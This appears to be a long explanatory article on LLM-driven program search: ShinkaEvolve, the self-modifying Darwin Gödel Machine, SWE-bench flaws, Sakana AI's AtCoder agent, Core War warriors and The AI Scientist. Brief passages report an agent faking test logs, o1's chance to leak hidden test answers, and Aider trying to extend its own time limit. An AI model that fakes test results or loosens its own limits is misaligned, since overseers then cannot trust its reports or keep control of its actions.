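Lange and colleagues ran ablations on the circle problem to test what each part of ShinkaEvolve contributes. They first compared three ways of choosing a parent. Always editing the starting program did worst. Always editing the best program so far worked well early on but soon stopped improving, while choosing parents with the weighted formula continued to produce better programs.

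Filtering out near-copies made a large difference. Asking a second language model about them added little, so most of the gain came from the embeddings. The bandit rule beat both a single model and an even mix of models. The researchers called its lead significant in one place and slight in another, so it is unclear how much the rule helps.

These ablations compare versions of ShinkaEvolve with each other. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. In the first, they asked a language model for many programs independently and kept the best. In the second, they asked for a batch of programs, showed the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, and asked for another batch.

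The researchers gave each method $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They used the same plain prompts and only models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. These two simple methods took 1 to 3 hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about 10. On the contest programs, where every method could generate 50 candidates, both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems.

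The study is limited because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem and couldn't use models from several companies as it normally does. But the comparison is hard to dismiss as a rival's attack, because Risi is a researcher at the lab, Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI, and Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs.

The two sets of results are more consistent than they seem, because circle packing was one of the problems where ShinkaEvolve beat both simple methods, with 2.63598 against 2.63590 for batches and 2.632 for independent samples. The ablations therefore probably show a real benefit on a problem that suits ShinkaEvolve, but they are weak evidence that the same parts help on other problems. In its June 2026 announcement, Sakana AI wrote that ShinkaEvolve had needed only 150 samples for problems that "brute-force search treats as intractable". That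 is an exaggeration for circle packing, where simple sampling came within 0.2% of the record.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that, on one of the nine problems, the formulation mattered more than the search method. The goal was to find the lowest possible value of a certain bound. The best value had been 0.3523, and every method, including AlphaEvolve, lowered it to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, all the methods they tried reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. People had to devise the new formulation because ShinkaEvolve doesn't change the problem it is given. Lange and colleagues list this among its limits, along with the need for a clear numerical score.

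### Later results

Other systems soon matched ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing record. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) lists several that had reached 2.635983 by January 2026, including a newer version of AlphaEvolve. In April, *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) came close using two openly available models. It didn't run any programs during the search, but ranked them by the models' confidence.

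Other systems needed fewer attempts. *optimize_anything* (2026) matched the record for $3.18, while OpenEvolve, an open copy of AlphaEvolve, fell short using the same language model and three times as many attempts. By October the puzzle was no longer a difficult test. In *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), every method matched the record in at least one run, and a method named GEPA did so first.

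| System | Published | Sum of radii | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 2025 | 2.635983 | 150 |
| *ASI-Evolve* | March 2026 | 2.63597 | 17 |
| *optimize_anything* | May 2026 | 2.63598 | 63 |
| GEPA | October 2026 | 2.63598 | 8 |

These numbers aren't a fair comparison of the search methods, because the systems used different language models and prompts. Newer models write better code, and some may have been trained on solutions to this puzzle, since ShinkaEvolve's code is public. Better solutions can still be found for larger versions of the puzzle. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) set ten new records for packings of 101 to 114 circles, using a simple program-evolution loop at a cost of $28.

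A bigger change is to let the language model learn during the search. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system, TTT-Discover, generates 512 programs at a time, scores them and uses the scores to adjust the model's weights before the next batch. The training strongly favours the best programs, because a discovery needs only one success. After 50 batches, it has tried 25,600 programs at a cost of around $500, so it is far less sample-efficient than ShinkaEvolve.

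Training the model can produce better results, however. In the fishing-net contest, TTT-Discover started from the same ALE-Agent program as ShinkaEvolve and scored 567,062. ShinkaEvolve had scored 558,026 with stronger language models, and the best human had scored 566,997. The best of 25,600 programs from the untrained model scored only 554,171. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the model for one problem at a time and did not try to make it better at solving others.

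## How does the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite its own code?

ShinkaEvolve improves whatever program its user supplies, but the language models and scaffold that write the edits stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, applies a similar search to the coding agent itself. An agent edits a copy of its own code, and the edited copy can later do the same. An edit that makes the agent better at programming should also make it better at writing the next edit. Two decades earlier, Schmidhuber had designed a stricter machine of this kind, which changes itself only after proving that the change will help.

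### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. The solver acts in the world to earn rewards, while the other part searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms, which are formal statements that describe the machine's hardware, its code, what its designers know about the environment, and how to measure success. A typical measure, which Schmidhuber calls utility, is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

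The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine, together with a proof that

utility(rewrite now) > utility(leave the code alone and keep searching)

Once it has both, the machine runs the rewriting program, which can replace the solver, the axioms or the proof searcher itself. It can even replace the measure of success, but only if the new measure is provably better by the standard of the old one.

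The test is hard to pass because the right-hand side of the inequality accounts for better rewrites the machine might find if it kept searching. Suppose a rewrite would double the machine's speed, but searching for another minute would turn up one that makes it ten times faster. If the extra speed is worth more than the lost minute, the inequality is false and the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine carries out is therefore the best available choice, given its axioms and its way of searching. The machine's proof for each rewrite must also cover the effect on all later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate method for improving the way it improves.

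Some proofs of this kind are easy. If a change makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove the change is worth making without calculating either utility exactly.

The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Many useful rewrites have no proof that they are useful, so the machine has to ignore them. It also has to ignore a good rewrite if it can't find the proof in time. Schmidhuber wasn't troubled by this, since he thought people could do little better in such cases.

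Time is the bigger practical problem. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and gives each one K^(−l) of its time, where K is the number of available instructions and l is the program's length. With 10 available instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 10^(−20) of the time. Even if that program needs only 20 steps to produce the right proof, the search will take about 2 × 10^21 steps, or roughly 60,000 years at a billion steps per second. A Gödel machine could speed up its own searcher, but only after finding a proof that the speedup is worthwhile. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which theorems to build in from the start so that the machine wouldn't have to prove them.

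Even writing the axioms would be hopeless for an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests. Whether this seemingly useful tool helps a coding agent depends on how the model learned to use tools, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Proving that it helps would require predicting how billions of weights respond to it. An engineer would simply install the tool and see whether the agent solves more tasks.

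Testing self-made changes was also an older idea. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, let a learning system modify itself, periodically checked whether rewards had come faster since each change, and undid the changes that had not helped. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb but depended heavily on its user to weed out the bad ones, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a language model write the changes and judges them with a standard programming test. "Darwin" refers to its archive of earlier agents, which works like the archive of an evolutionary search.

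### One round of self-modification

The archive starts with one simple coding agent that runs on a frozen language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool can only show or overwrite a whole file, so fixing one line with it means rewriting the entire file. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple so that any improvement would be easy to see.

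The Darwin Gödel Machine ran separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and the report and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests check the fix. Polyglot has smaller exercises in six programming languages, and the agent usually writes each solution from scratch in a single file.

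Each round begins with the choice of a parent. An agent i with benchmark score αᵢ becomes the parent with probability

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σwⱼ, where wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of agent i's children that can still edit code. The formula is nearly the same as ShinkaEvolve's, but it compares each score with a fixed 0.5 instead of the median. Broken children don't count, so a failed edit doesn't lower an agent's chance of being selected again. Agents with perfect scores are excluded, though none came close to one.

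An agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to be chosen as the original agent, which scores 20%, if both have the same number of children. But once the 50% agent has ten working children, the original agent is more likely to be chosen if it still has none.

Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, proposes a change. It reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, along with the hidden tests and their results. It then proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. This account comes from the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper, though they also write that the parent analyses its own test logs. The researchers chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they could use. They also gave it a lot of advice, such as to make tools work for any project and to avoid loops that might never end.

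The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code, inside an isolated sandbox. This is a programming task much like the ones in the benchmark. The whole method depends on that similarity, because it uses the benchmark score as a proxy for the agent's ability to improve itself.

Testing a new agent is expensive, so the system does it in stages:

- Every new agent gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code.
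- If it can, it gets another 50.
- If it solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it gets 140 more, which makes 200 in total.

Polyglot testing uses only the first two stages. OpenAI's o3-mini powers the agents during these tests, but Claude still writes the edits to their code. An agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if its score is worse than its parent's. The system repeats this process for 80 rounds, creating one new agent in each.

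o1 has access to the hidden tests, so it could leak the answers in its request. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and the edited code by hand and found no sign of this.

### What the agents changed

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. It was six edits away from the original agent:

1. It checks whether its solution is empty or changes only test files, and if so it tries again, up to three attempts in all.
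2. It can view selected lines of a file.
3. It can replace one exact piece of text without rewriting the file, as long as that text occurs only once.
4. When a conversation gets too long for the model, it summarizes the older part and continues.
5. It produces up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each and picks the best.
6. It shows the model its earlier solutions and their test results before the next attempt.

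All six are sensible, and a programmer who watched the original agent fail would probably have thought of most of them. The fifth relied partly on the starting code, which already contained functions for running a project's tests and for choosing between tied solutions. The agent's main routine didn't use these functions, so the agent had to connect them, which is useful but less inventive than devising the whole procedure.

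The edits are not fully general either. The first edit detects test files by a few simple patterns in their paths, such as a top-level folder named "tests". In a project that keeps its tests in nested folders, a solution that changed only tests could pass the check.

The best agent's ancestors in rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The best Polyglot agent followed a similar path and developed similar features, including repeated attempts guided by test results and an editing tool that can insert text and undo changes.

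Zhang and colleagues compared the result with software written by people. In April 2025, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced was a version of OpenHands that also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The search started with a much weaker agent and caught up with skilled human designers, but did not overtake them. Closed commercial agents were still ahead. On Polyglot, the search's best agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for over a year.

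### How noisy are the scores?

A language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a small set of tasks may happen to suit a particular agent. With 200 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A gain of 30 points is much too large to be explained by this noise.

The best agent's score is probably still somewhat inflated, as it was for ShinkaEvolve's maths scaffold. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% for the original agent to 38.0% for the best one. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same two agents on the full benchmark, the original scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. The score still more than doubled, but the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5.

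They did not report a similar check on all 500 SWE-bench tasks. A seven-point drop there would leave 43%, still more than twice the starting score. The 200 tasks don't seem unusually easy, since OpenHands did slightly better on the full set, with 53.0%. But the tasks are not very varied. According to the task lists in the paper's appendix, 153 come from the web framework Django and the rest from two other projects.

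Luck can also affect the search itself, because one good early edit may lead to many more. Only repeated runs can show how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot search three times and got an average score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the method seems fairly reliable there. These scores are probably from the small task set, with the same upward bias. For SWE-bench they reported only one run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

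### Does self-improvement make the difference?

Zhang and colleagues used an ablation to test whether the agents got better at improving themselves. A better agent at the end doesn't show this, because the original agent might have found the same features if it had written every edit. In the ablation, the search could still pick any agent in the archive as the starting point for a change, but the original agent always did the programming.

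A second ablation removed the archive, so each round built on the most recent working agent. In a further comparison, the system kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before the search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
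| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent wrote every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Self-improvement accounts for the other 11 points, a little over a third of the total gain. The split on Polyglot is similar. With the original agent writing the edits, early progress was good but soon levelled off.

The agents in the full version also broke their own code less often. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 when the original agent did all the programming. This fits the idea that improved agents are better at modifying themselves. It also means the full version had more working agents to choose from, so part of its lead may come from having more chances rather than better edits.

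Without the archive, only 26 new agents worked as well, even though the agents were editing themselves. They made almost no progress on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. A bad edit stayed in place and made the next edit harder. Allowing a return to the best agent recovered most of the loss on SWE-bench, and allowing weaker parents added about ten more points.

These comparisons are useful, but the SWE-bench figures again come from one run per version. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the simpler method of generating 80 independent rewrites of the original agent and keeping the best. That comparison would be worth having because Gideoni and colleagues later found that independent sampling often did as well as ShinkaEvolve.

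### Do the improvements work with other models?

To test whether the edits did more than make up for quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model in the original and best agents, with no further search. Edits that only made up for those quirks would be of little use once a new model came out.

| Search run on | Model in the agent | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
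| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the original agent, but its score tripled in the improved agent, which had better tools. The original scaffold was evidently limiting the newer model, perhaps because the model had to overwrite whole files in large projects.

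The Polyglot agent's improvements hardly carried over to either Claude model, raising the score by little more than one point, or about three tasks. Zhang and colleagues still took these results as further evidence that the improvements are general. A more natural reading is that this search mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't. The starting scores support this reading, since both Claude models did more than twice as well as o3-mini in the original agent.

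The researchers also tested agents on benchmarks other than the ones they were developed on. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent produced only a small gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. In another test, an agent developed mainly on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one developed on all the languages. Memorized answers to particular tasks could not have produced these gains, so the tests support the researchers' manual check for cheating. The results also suggest that agents develop more widely useful habits from large, messy projects than from short exercises.

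### The parts it cannot change

The frozen model limits the agents, as in any search that edits only the scaffold. But scaffold changes are usually quicker to make and easier to reverse than model changes, according to Ren and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues suggested that future agents could rewrite their own training code to produce a new model, but they did not try this because it would have needed far more compute.

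The agents also have no access to the search that produces them. People wrote the formula for choosing parents, the archive rules and the testing thresholds, and these stay the same for all 80 rounds. The theoretical Gödel machine could rewrite the equivalent parts of itself, so the practical version is more limited in this respect. Later systems let agents edit more of the improvement procedure.

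Another limit is that o1, which supplies the ideas, never improves, even as the agents get better at carrying them out. Zhang and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to having the agents diagnose themselves, but their results don't show how well that would work.

The system also assumes that fixing bugs in other people's software is good practice for redesigning a coding agent. Both tasks involve reading unfamiliar code and changing it without breaking anything. But a benchmark score doesn't measure how good an agent's future descendants will be, and an agent can look better than it is, as in a separate experiment where the researchers found false test logs. A direct test would give several agents the same starting code, let each make many edits and compare the results.

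### What the SWE-bench scores are worth now

A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified is low by later standards. The best systems had reached 80.9% by February 2026. OpenAI, which had released the benchmark in August 2024, stopped reporting results on it that month.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. Experienced engineers checked 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the problem and still fail. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

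The other reason was contamination, which means that a model has seen the test questions or answers in its training data. The benchmark uses public projects, so the original fixes are all online. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three newer models about each task, and found that all of them could recall some of the material. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a feature that the project added only later. All four tasks that OpenAI used to illustrate contamination are among the 200 that Zhang and colleagues used.

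This doesn't erase the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. The original and best agents used the same model, so both had access to any fixes it had memorized, although an agent with three attempts may have had more chances to recall one. Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, a less popular benchmark, partly because they knew that SWE-bench was probably in many models' training data. The flawed tests matter more for agents that score near the top of the scale than for one that solved half the tasks.

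A large gain from a better scaffold is also quite ordinary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores rose significantly after the research group upgraded its scaffold, testing environment and token limits in February 2026. Its standard setup now includes a tool for viewing and editing files. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had to build much of that tool themselves, so part of their 30-point gain reflects their limited starting tools.

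Even valid tests cover only part of what makes a fix good. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have accepted only about half of the AI-written changes that passed the hidden tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The AI agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, so they might have done better in normal work.

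The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses its agents by the same kind of automatic test, although METR did not review any of its work. If two agents both pass, the one that writes cleaner code gets no advantage. This could become a problem over many rounds, because agents have to work on the code their ancestors wrote.

The tasks are also fairly easy by professional standards. In a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain described them as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar projects. In METR's sample, the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. Rewriting a scaffold so that it tries several solutions and compares them is a larger job, and designing a new way to train a model is larger still.

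OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but five months later its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argued that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a second score on cleaner tasks. Zhang and colleagues listed every task they used and promised to release the agents' full logs, so other researchers could recalculate the scores without the tasks known to be flawed.

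## What happened when AI-written programs competed with people and with each other?

Benchmark answers can leak into a model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench, but only the organisers of a live contest see the problem before it starts. Sakana AI has entered its ALE-Agent in several live contests, and in December 2025 it won one against 804 people. A month later, Sakana AI and MIT published Digital Red Queen, in which programs written by a language model fight each other inside a simulated computer. In both projects, the programs improved without any change to the language models writing them.

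### Contests with no perfect answer

AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs several kinds of programming contest. In most of them a program is either right or wrong, but in its heuristic contests programs are ranked by how good their solutions are, because the problems are far too large for any computer to solve perfectly. One past problem was to pick 50 delivery orders out of 1,000 and plan the shortest route for them, which allows roughly 10^200 combinations. These contests last between four hours and two weeks and attract about 1,000 programmers, some of whom solve such problems for a living.

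Many entrants use simulated annealing. The program starts from a tolerable solution and makes small random changes to it. It keeps every change that improves the solution. It also keeps some that make it worse, quite often at first but hardly ever towards the end. If it kept only improvements, it would get stuck at the first solution that no small change could improve. Accepting worse solutions early lets it move on while there is still time to find a better one.

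*ALE-Bench* (2025) introduced a benchmark that Sakana AI and AtCoder built from 40 past contest problems. It gives an AI system the same tools as a contestant and calculates where the system's program would have ranked. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reported that leading models did about as well as the top 50% of people when given four hours to refine their own programs. ALE-Agent reached the top 6.8%. The live contests are better evidence, though, because their problems are new.

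### How ALE-Agent works

The first version of ALE-Agent, from spring 2025, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its designers put advice about common contest techniques into the prompts and had the model write many different programs, so the agent could build on the best ones. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program perhaps a dozen times in four hours, while ALE-Agent produces hundreds or even thousands of candidates.

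After running each batch of programs, the version that won in December also has a language model summarize what worked and what didn't, and it uses these notes to write the next batch. In one note from the winning contest, the model compared the problem to compound interest. The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, or about 20 a minute for four hours.

The spring version sometimes failed to fix its own bugs, underestimated how long its code would take to run and exceeded the time limit, or kept refining a part of the program that barely affected the score. It also struggled in two-week contests and on problems that don't suit simulated annealing.

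### The apple machines

AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 took place on 14 December 2025 and lasted four hours. The problem involved machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. Each entrant's program had to decide which machines to upgrade, and in what order, over 500 steps. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the heuristic contests at AtCoder, said the main difficulty was choosing which machines to invest in overall. A program that changes its plan one step at a time can rarely get from one investment strategy to a very different one, because the plans in between are worse than both.

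The organisers expected entrants first to compare many overall plans with a quick, rough method and then to improve the most promising ones with simulated annealing. ALE-Agent's program also began with a rough plan. It used a greedy method, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment, and added randomness to produce varied plans. It also assigned value to machines before they were running, which the agent called "virtual power".

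The bigger difference was in the annealing, where the program made three kinds of large move in addition to the usual small changes. Each large move discarded a big part of the plan and rebuilt it greedily, so the program could switch strategy partway through the search. Sakana AI's analysis found that these moves contributed a lot to the final score. The program was also very fast because it used precomputed tables and many small optimizations that would have taken a person too long to work out.

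ALE-Agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, then immediately took first place in the provisional standings. It and a contestant called yosupo were close for a while, but ALE-Agent retook the lead about two and a half hours into the contest and kept it to the end.

Sakana AI described the winning algorithm as novel. It went beyond what the organisers had planned for, which Iwata said the agent's earlier solutions had tended not to do. But yosupo's program also used large moves, so at least one person had the same central idea under the same time pressure. Iwata thought ALE-Agent came out ahead because it rebuilt its plans in more varied ways. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to do badly on it. He was stunned by the result and impressed by the annealing, but after reading the logs he judged that people still did better on the greedy part.

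It is hard to tell how much the lessons helped. In its June 2026 announcement, Sakana AI wrote that the agent had won by learning from its failures, "not by burning more inference", meaning more use of language models. But in its report on the contest six months earlier, the company had credited the large number of model calls along with the lessons and the expert advice in the prompts, and said it still had to find out which parts of the design mattered most. Testing the agent without the lessons, but with the same number of calls, could help show how much they contributed.

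The win was also well above the agent's usual level. In two contests in spring 2025, each with more than 1,000 people, it had come 154th and 21st. Contest 058 was its first victory, and its rating across all its contests up to then would have put it 66th among active contestants.

ALE-Agent rose from 154th place to first because its designers changed how it worked and OpenAI and Google released better models for it to use, not because it improved itself. The agent's notes improve its next attempts at the same problem, but they don't retrain the models or rewrite the agent. Using them is therefore a looser kind of self-improvement than the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

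### AI entrants in 2026

ALE-Agent's win looked less exceptional by the following summer. Each year, AtCoder invites twelve of the best contestants to a final in Tokyo. In the 2025 heuristic final, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. For the July 2026 final, the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people, but an OpenAI system won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

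The next day OpenAI's system also won the final for problems with exact answers. It solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved, and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reported that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold for using more compute on each problem. If a small scaffold is enough to beat the best human programmers, some of what Sakana AI built into ALE-Agent by hand may no longer be necessary.

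AtCoder responded by changing its rules. It had allowed contestants to use AI for ideas and code, but not to have AI repeatedly and automatically improve a program based on its scores. ALE-Agent does this and competed with special permission. Since 29 August 2026, AtCoder has banned generative AI from its short heuristic contests, except for translation and simple code completion. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explained that AI could now do most of the work from the problem statement alone, and that contestants who paid for better AI would have an unfair advantage. AtCoder plans to split its long contests into two divisions, one for people only and one for people with AI.

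### Programs that fight in memory

An AtCoder problem stays the same however good the entries get. For *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) wanted a problem that gets harder as the programs improve. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in place. Biologists also use the name to describe how species must keep adapting because their rivals do.

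The contest takes place in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Small programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each of which holds one instruction. The warriors take turns executing one instruction each. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those that hold another warrior's code. One instruction, DAT, ends any process that tries to execute it, so a warrior can kill an opponent by placing a DAT in a cell the opponent is about to execute. Some warriors scatter DATs across memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

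Digital Red Queen starts with one warrior. In the first round, it searches for a program that beats this warrior. In the second, it searches for one that beats both the original warrior and the first winner in a shared battle. Each round's winner is added, unchanged, to the opponents for later rounds.

A battle of N warriors lasts up to T time steps, and at each step the warriors still alive share N/T points equally:

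fitness = Σ (N/T) · (1 / number of warriors alive), added up over the steps that a warrior survives

If two warriors fight and one dies halfway, both earn 0.5 points in the first half and the survivor earns another 1 in the second, so it wins by 1.5 to 0.5. If both survive to the end, each gets 1. A warrior can therefore score well by hiding, but it has to kill its opponent to score more than 1.

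GPT-4.1 mini writes the warriors. For each change, it receives a manual for the game's language and an existing warrior to improve, but no information about how that warrior fared in battle. The search archives warriors in a grid, arranged by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. Each square holds only the best warrior of its type, so a mediocre warrior with an unusual strategy can stay in the archive.

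### Did the warriors get better?

Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds against each of 294 warriors written by people, with 1,000 attempts per opponent.

| Warriors written by GPT-4.1 mini | Share of human warriors beaten |
|---|---|
| One warrior without any search | 1.7% |
| Eight warriors without any search, taken together | 22.1% |
| 294 evolved warriors, taken together | 89.1% (96.3% with ties) |
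| One evolved warrior, on average | 27.9% (with ties) |

The evolved warriors were specialists. Nearly every human warrior lost to or tied with at least one of them, but each evolved warrior did badly against most opponents it hadn't trained on. The table may also overstate the benefit of evolution, because it compares 1,000 evolutionary attempts per opponent with only eight samples.

The researchers ran the full version, with many rounds, 96 times, starting from different human-written warriors. To measure generality, they had the winner of each round fight 317 human-written warriors one at a time and counted the share it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds. One of the warriors they chose as examples beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4.4%, although the only human-written warrior it could have faced during the search was the one its run began with.

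Generality rose even when each new warrior had to beat only the latest winner, but that version often produced cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Making new warriors face the winners of up to ten earlier rounds cut the number of these cycles by 77%. The search did clearly worse, especially in later rounds, when the researchers replaced the grid with a single square, so that only the best warrior survived.

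Each round starts from the earlier winners, so later warriors are the product of more search as well as more opponents. The changing opposition is probably the main reason for their generality, given how narrow the specialists were. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes, because it didn't include one long search against a single opponent with as many attempts as a whole multi-round run.

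Surprisingly, warriors from separate runs behaved more alike as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its 317 scores against the human warriors, and these scores varied less between runs in later rounds. The warriors' code, measured by text embeddings, stayed as varied as before. The researchers compared this to insects and mammals evolving eyes separately. The effect is weak. It shows up only across many runs, and according to the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

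These results are mixed news for open-ended improvement. An arms race supplies new challenges without anyone having to write them, which a fixed benchmark can't do. But behaviour also changed less and less within each run, partly because the newest opponent is one of two in round 2 but one of twenty in round 20, when it hardly changes the task. The movement towards one general strategy also looks more like settling down than endless invention. And GPT-4.1 mini itself did not get better at writing warriors, since all the progress was in the programs it had to work from.

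### From Core War to cybersecurity

In June, Sakana AI wrote that Digital Red Queen "lays the foundation" for using recursive self-improvement in cybersecurity, with agents that find, exploit and patch weaknesses in an endless race. Kumar and colleagues were more cautious, writing that the ideas could in principle transfer to cybersecurity and suggesting that such methods be used to test systems by attacking them before release.

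Core War resembles real cybersecurity. Warriors crash each other by tampering with memory, as some real attacks do, and a defence that works against only one known attack is little use in either. Core War is also a safe place to study attack and defence, because its programs can't run on an ordinary computer.

But the game leaves out most of what makes security hard. Modern operating systems normally stop one program from writing into another's memory, so an attacker first has to find a flaw, often in a very large codebase. In Core War, any warrior can write to any memory cell, and a warrior has at most 100 instructions. A warrior also only has to survive, whereas a bank's server must keep serving customers during an attack. Digital Red Queen also leaves beaten warriors unchanged instead of patching them. A closer test would use real software, let both attacker and defender change, and reject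 any patch that broke the software's normal functions.

The closest thing to a real exploit was accidental. Some of the AI-written warriors produced extremely large numbers that the simulator wasn't built to handle, so Kumar and colleagues had to add code to deal with them.

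## How good were the papers written by The AI Scientist?

Scientific papers are harder to evaluate than Core War programs or contest entries because no program can reliably score them. To judge The AI Scientist's papers, Sakana AI and its university partners built an AI reviewer and sent three papers to human reviewers. One of the three scored well enough for a workshop at a leading conference. The researchers thought none was good enough for the conference itself, and they found that more than half of the test data in the successful paper might also have been in the training data. These evaluations cover versions 1 and 2 of The AI Scientist, not their 2026 successor, The Agentic Scientist.

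### From template to paper

Version 1 needed a code template written by people, as Lu, Lu and colleagues explained in *The AI Scientist* (2024). Each template contained a small working experiment, code for drawing charts and an empty paper with section headings. One of the three templates trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. People also supplied one or two sample ideas, such as changing the learning rate.

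A language model then proposes about 50 more ideas that start from the template's code. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops any idea too close to published work. For each remaining idea, the coding agent Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments, taking notes after each. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider has up to four attempts to fix it, though in some runs it tried to extend the time limit instead. Aider then draws the charts and writes the paper section by section, and the system searches the database again for papers to cite. Finally, the AI reviewer scores the paper.

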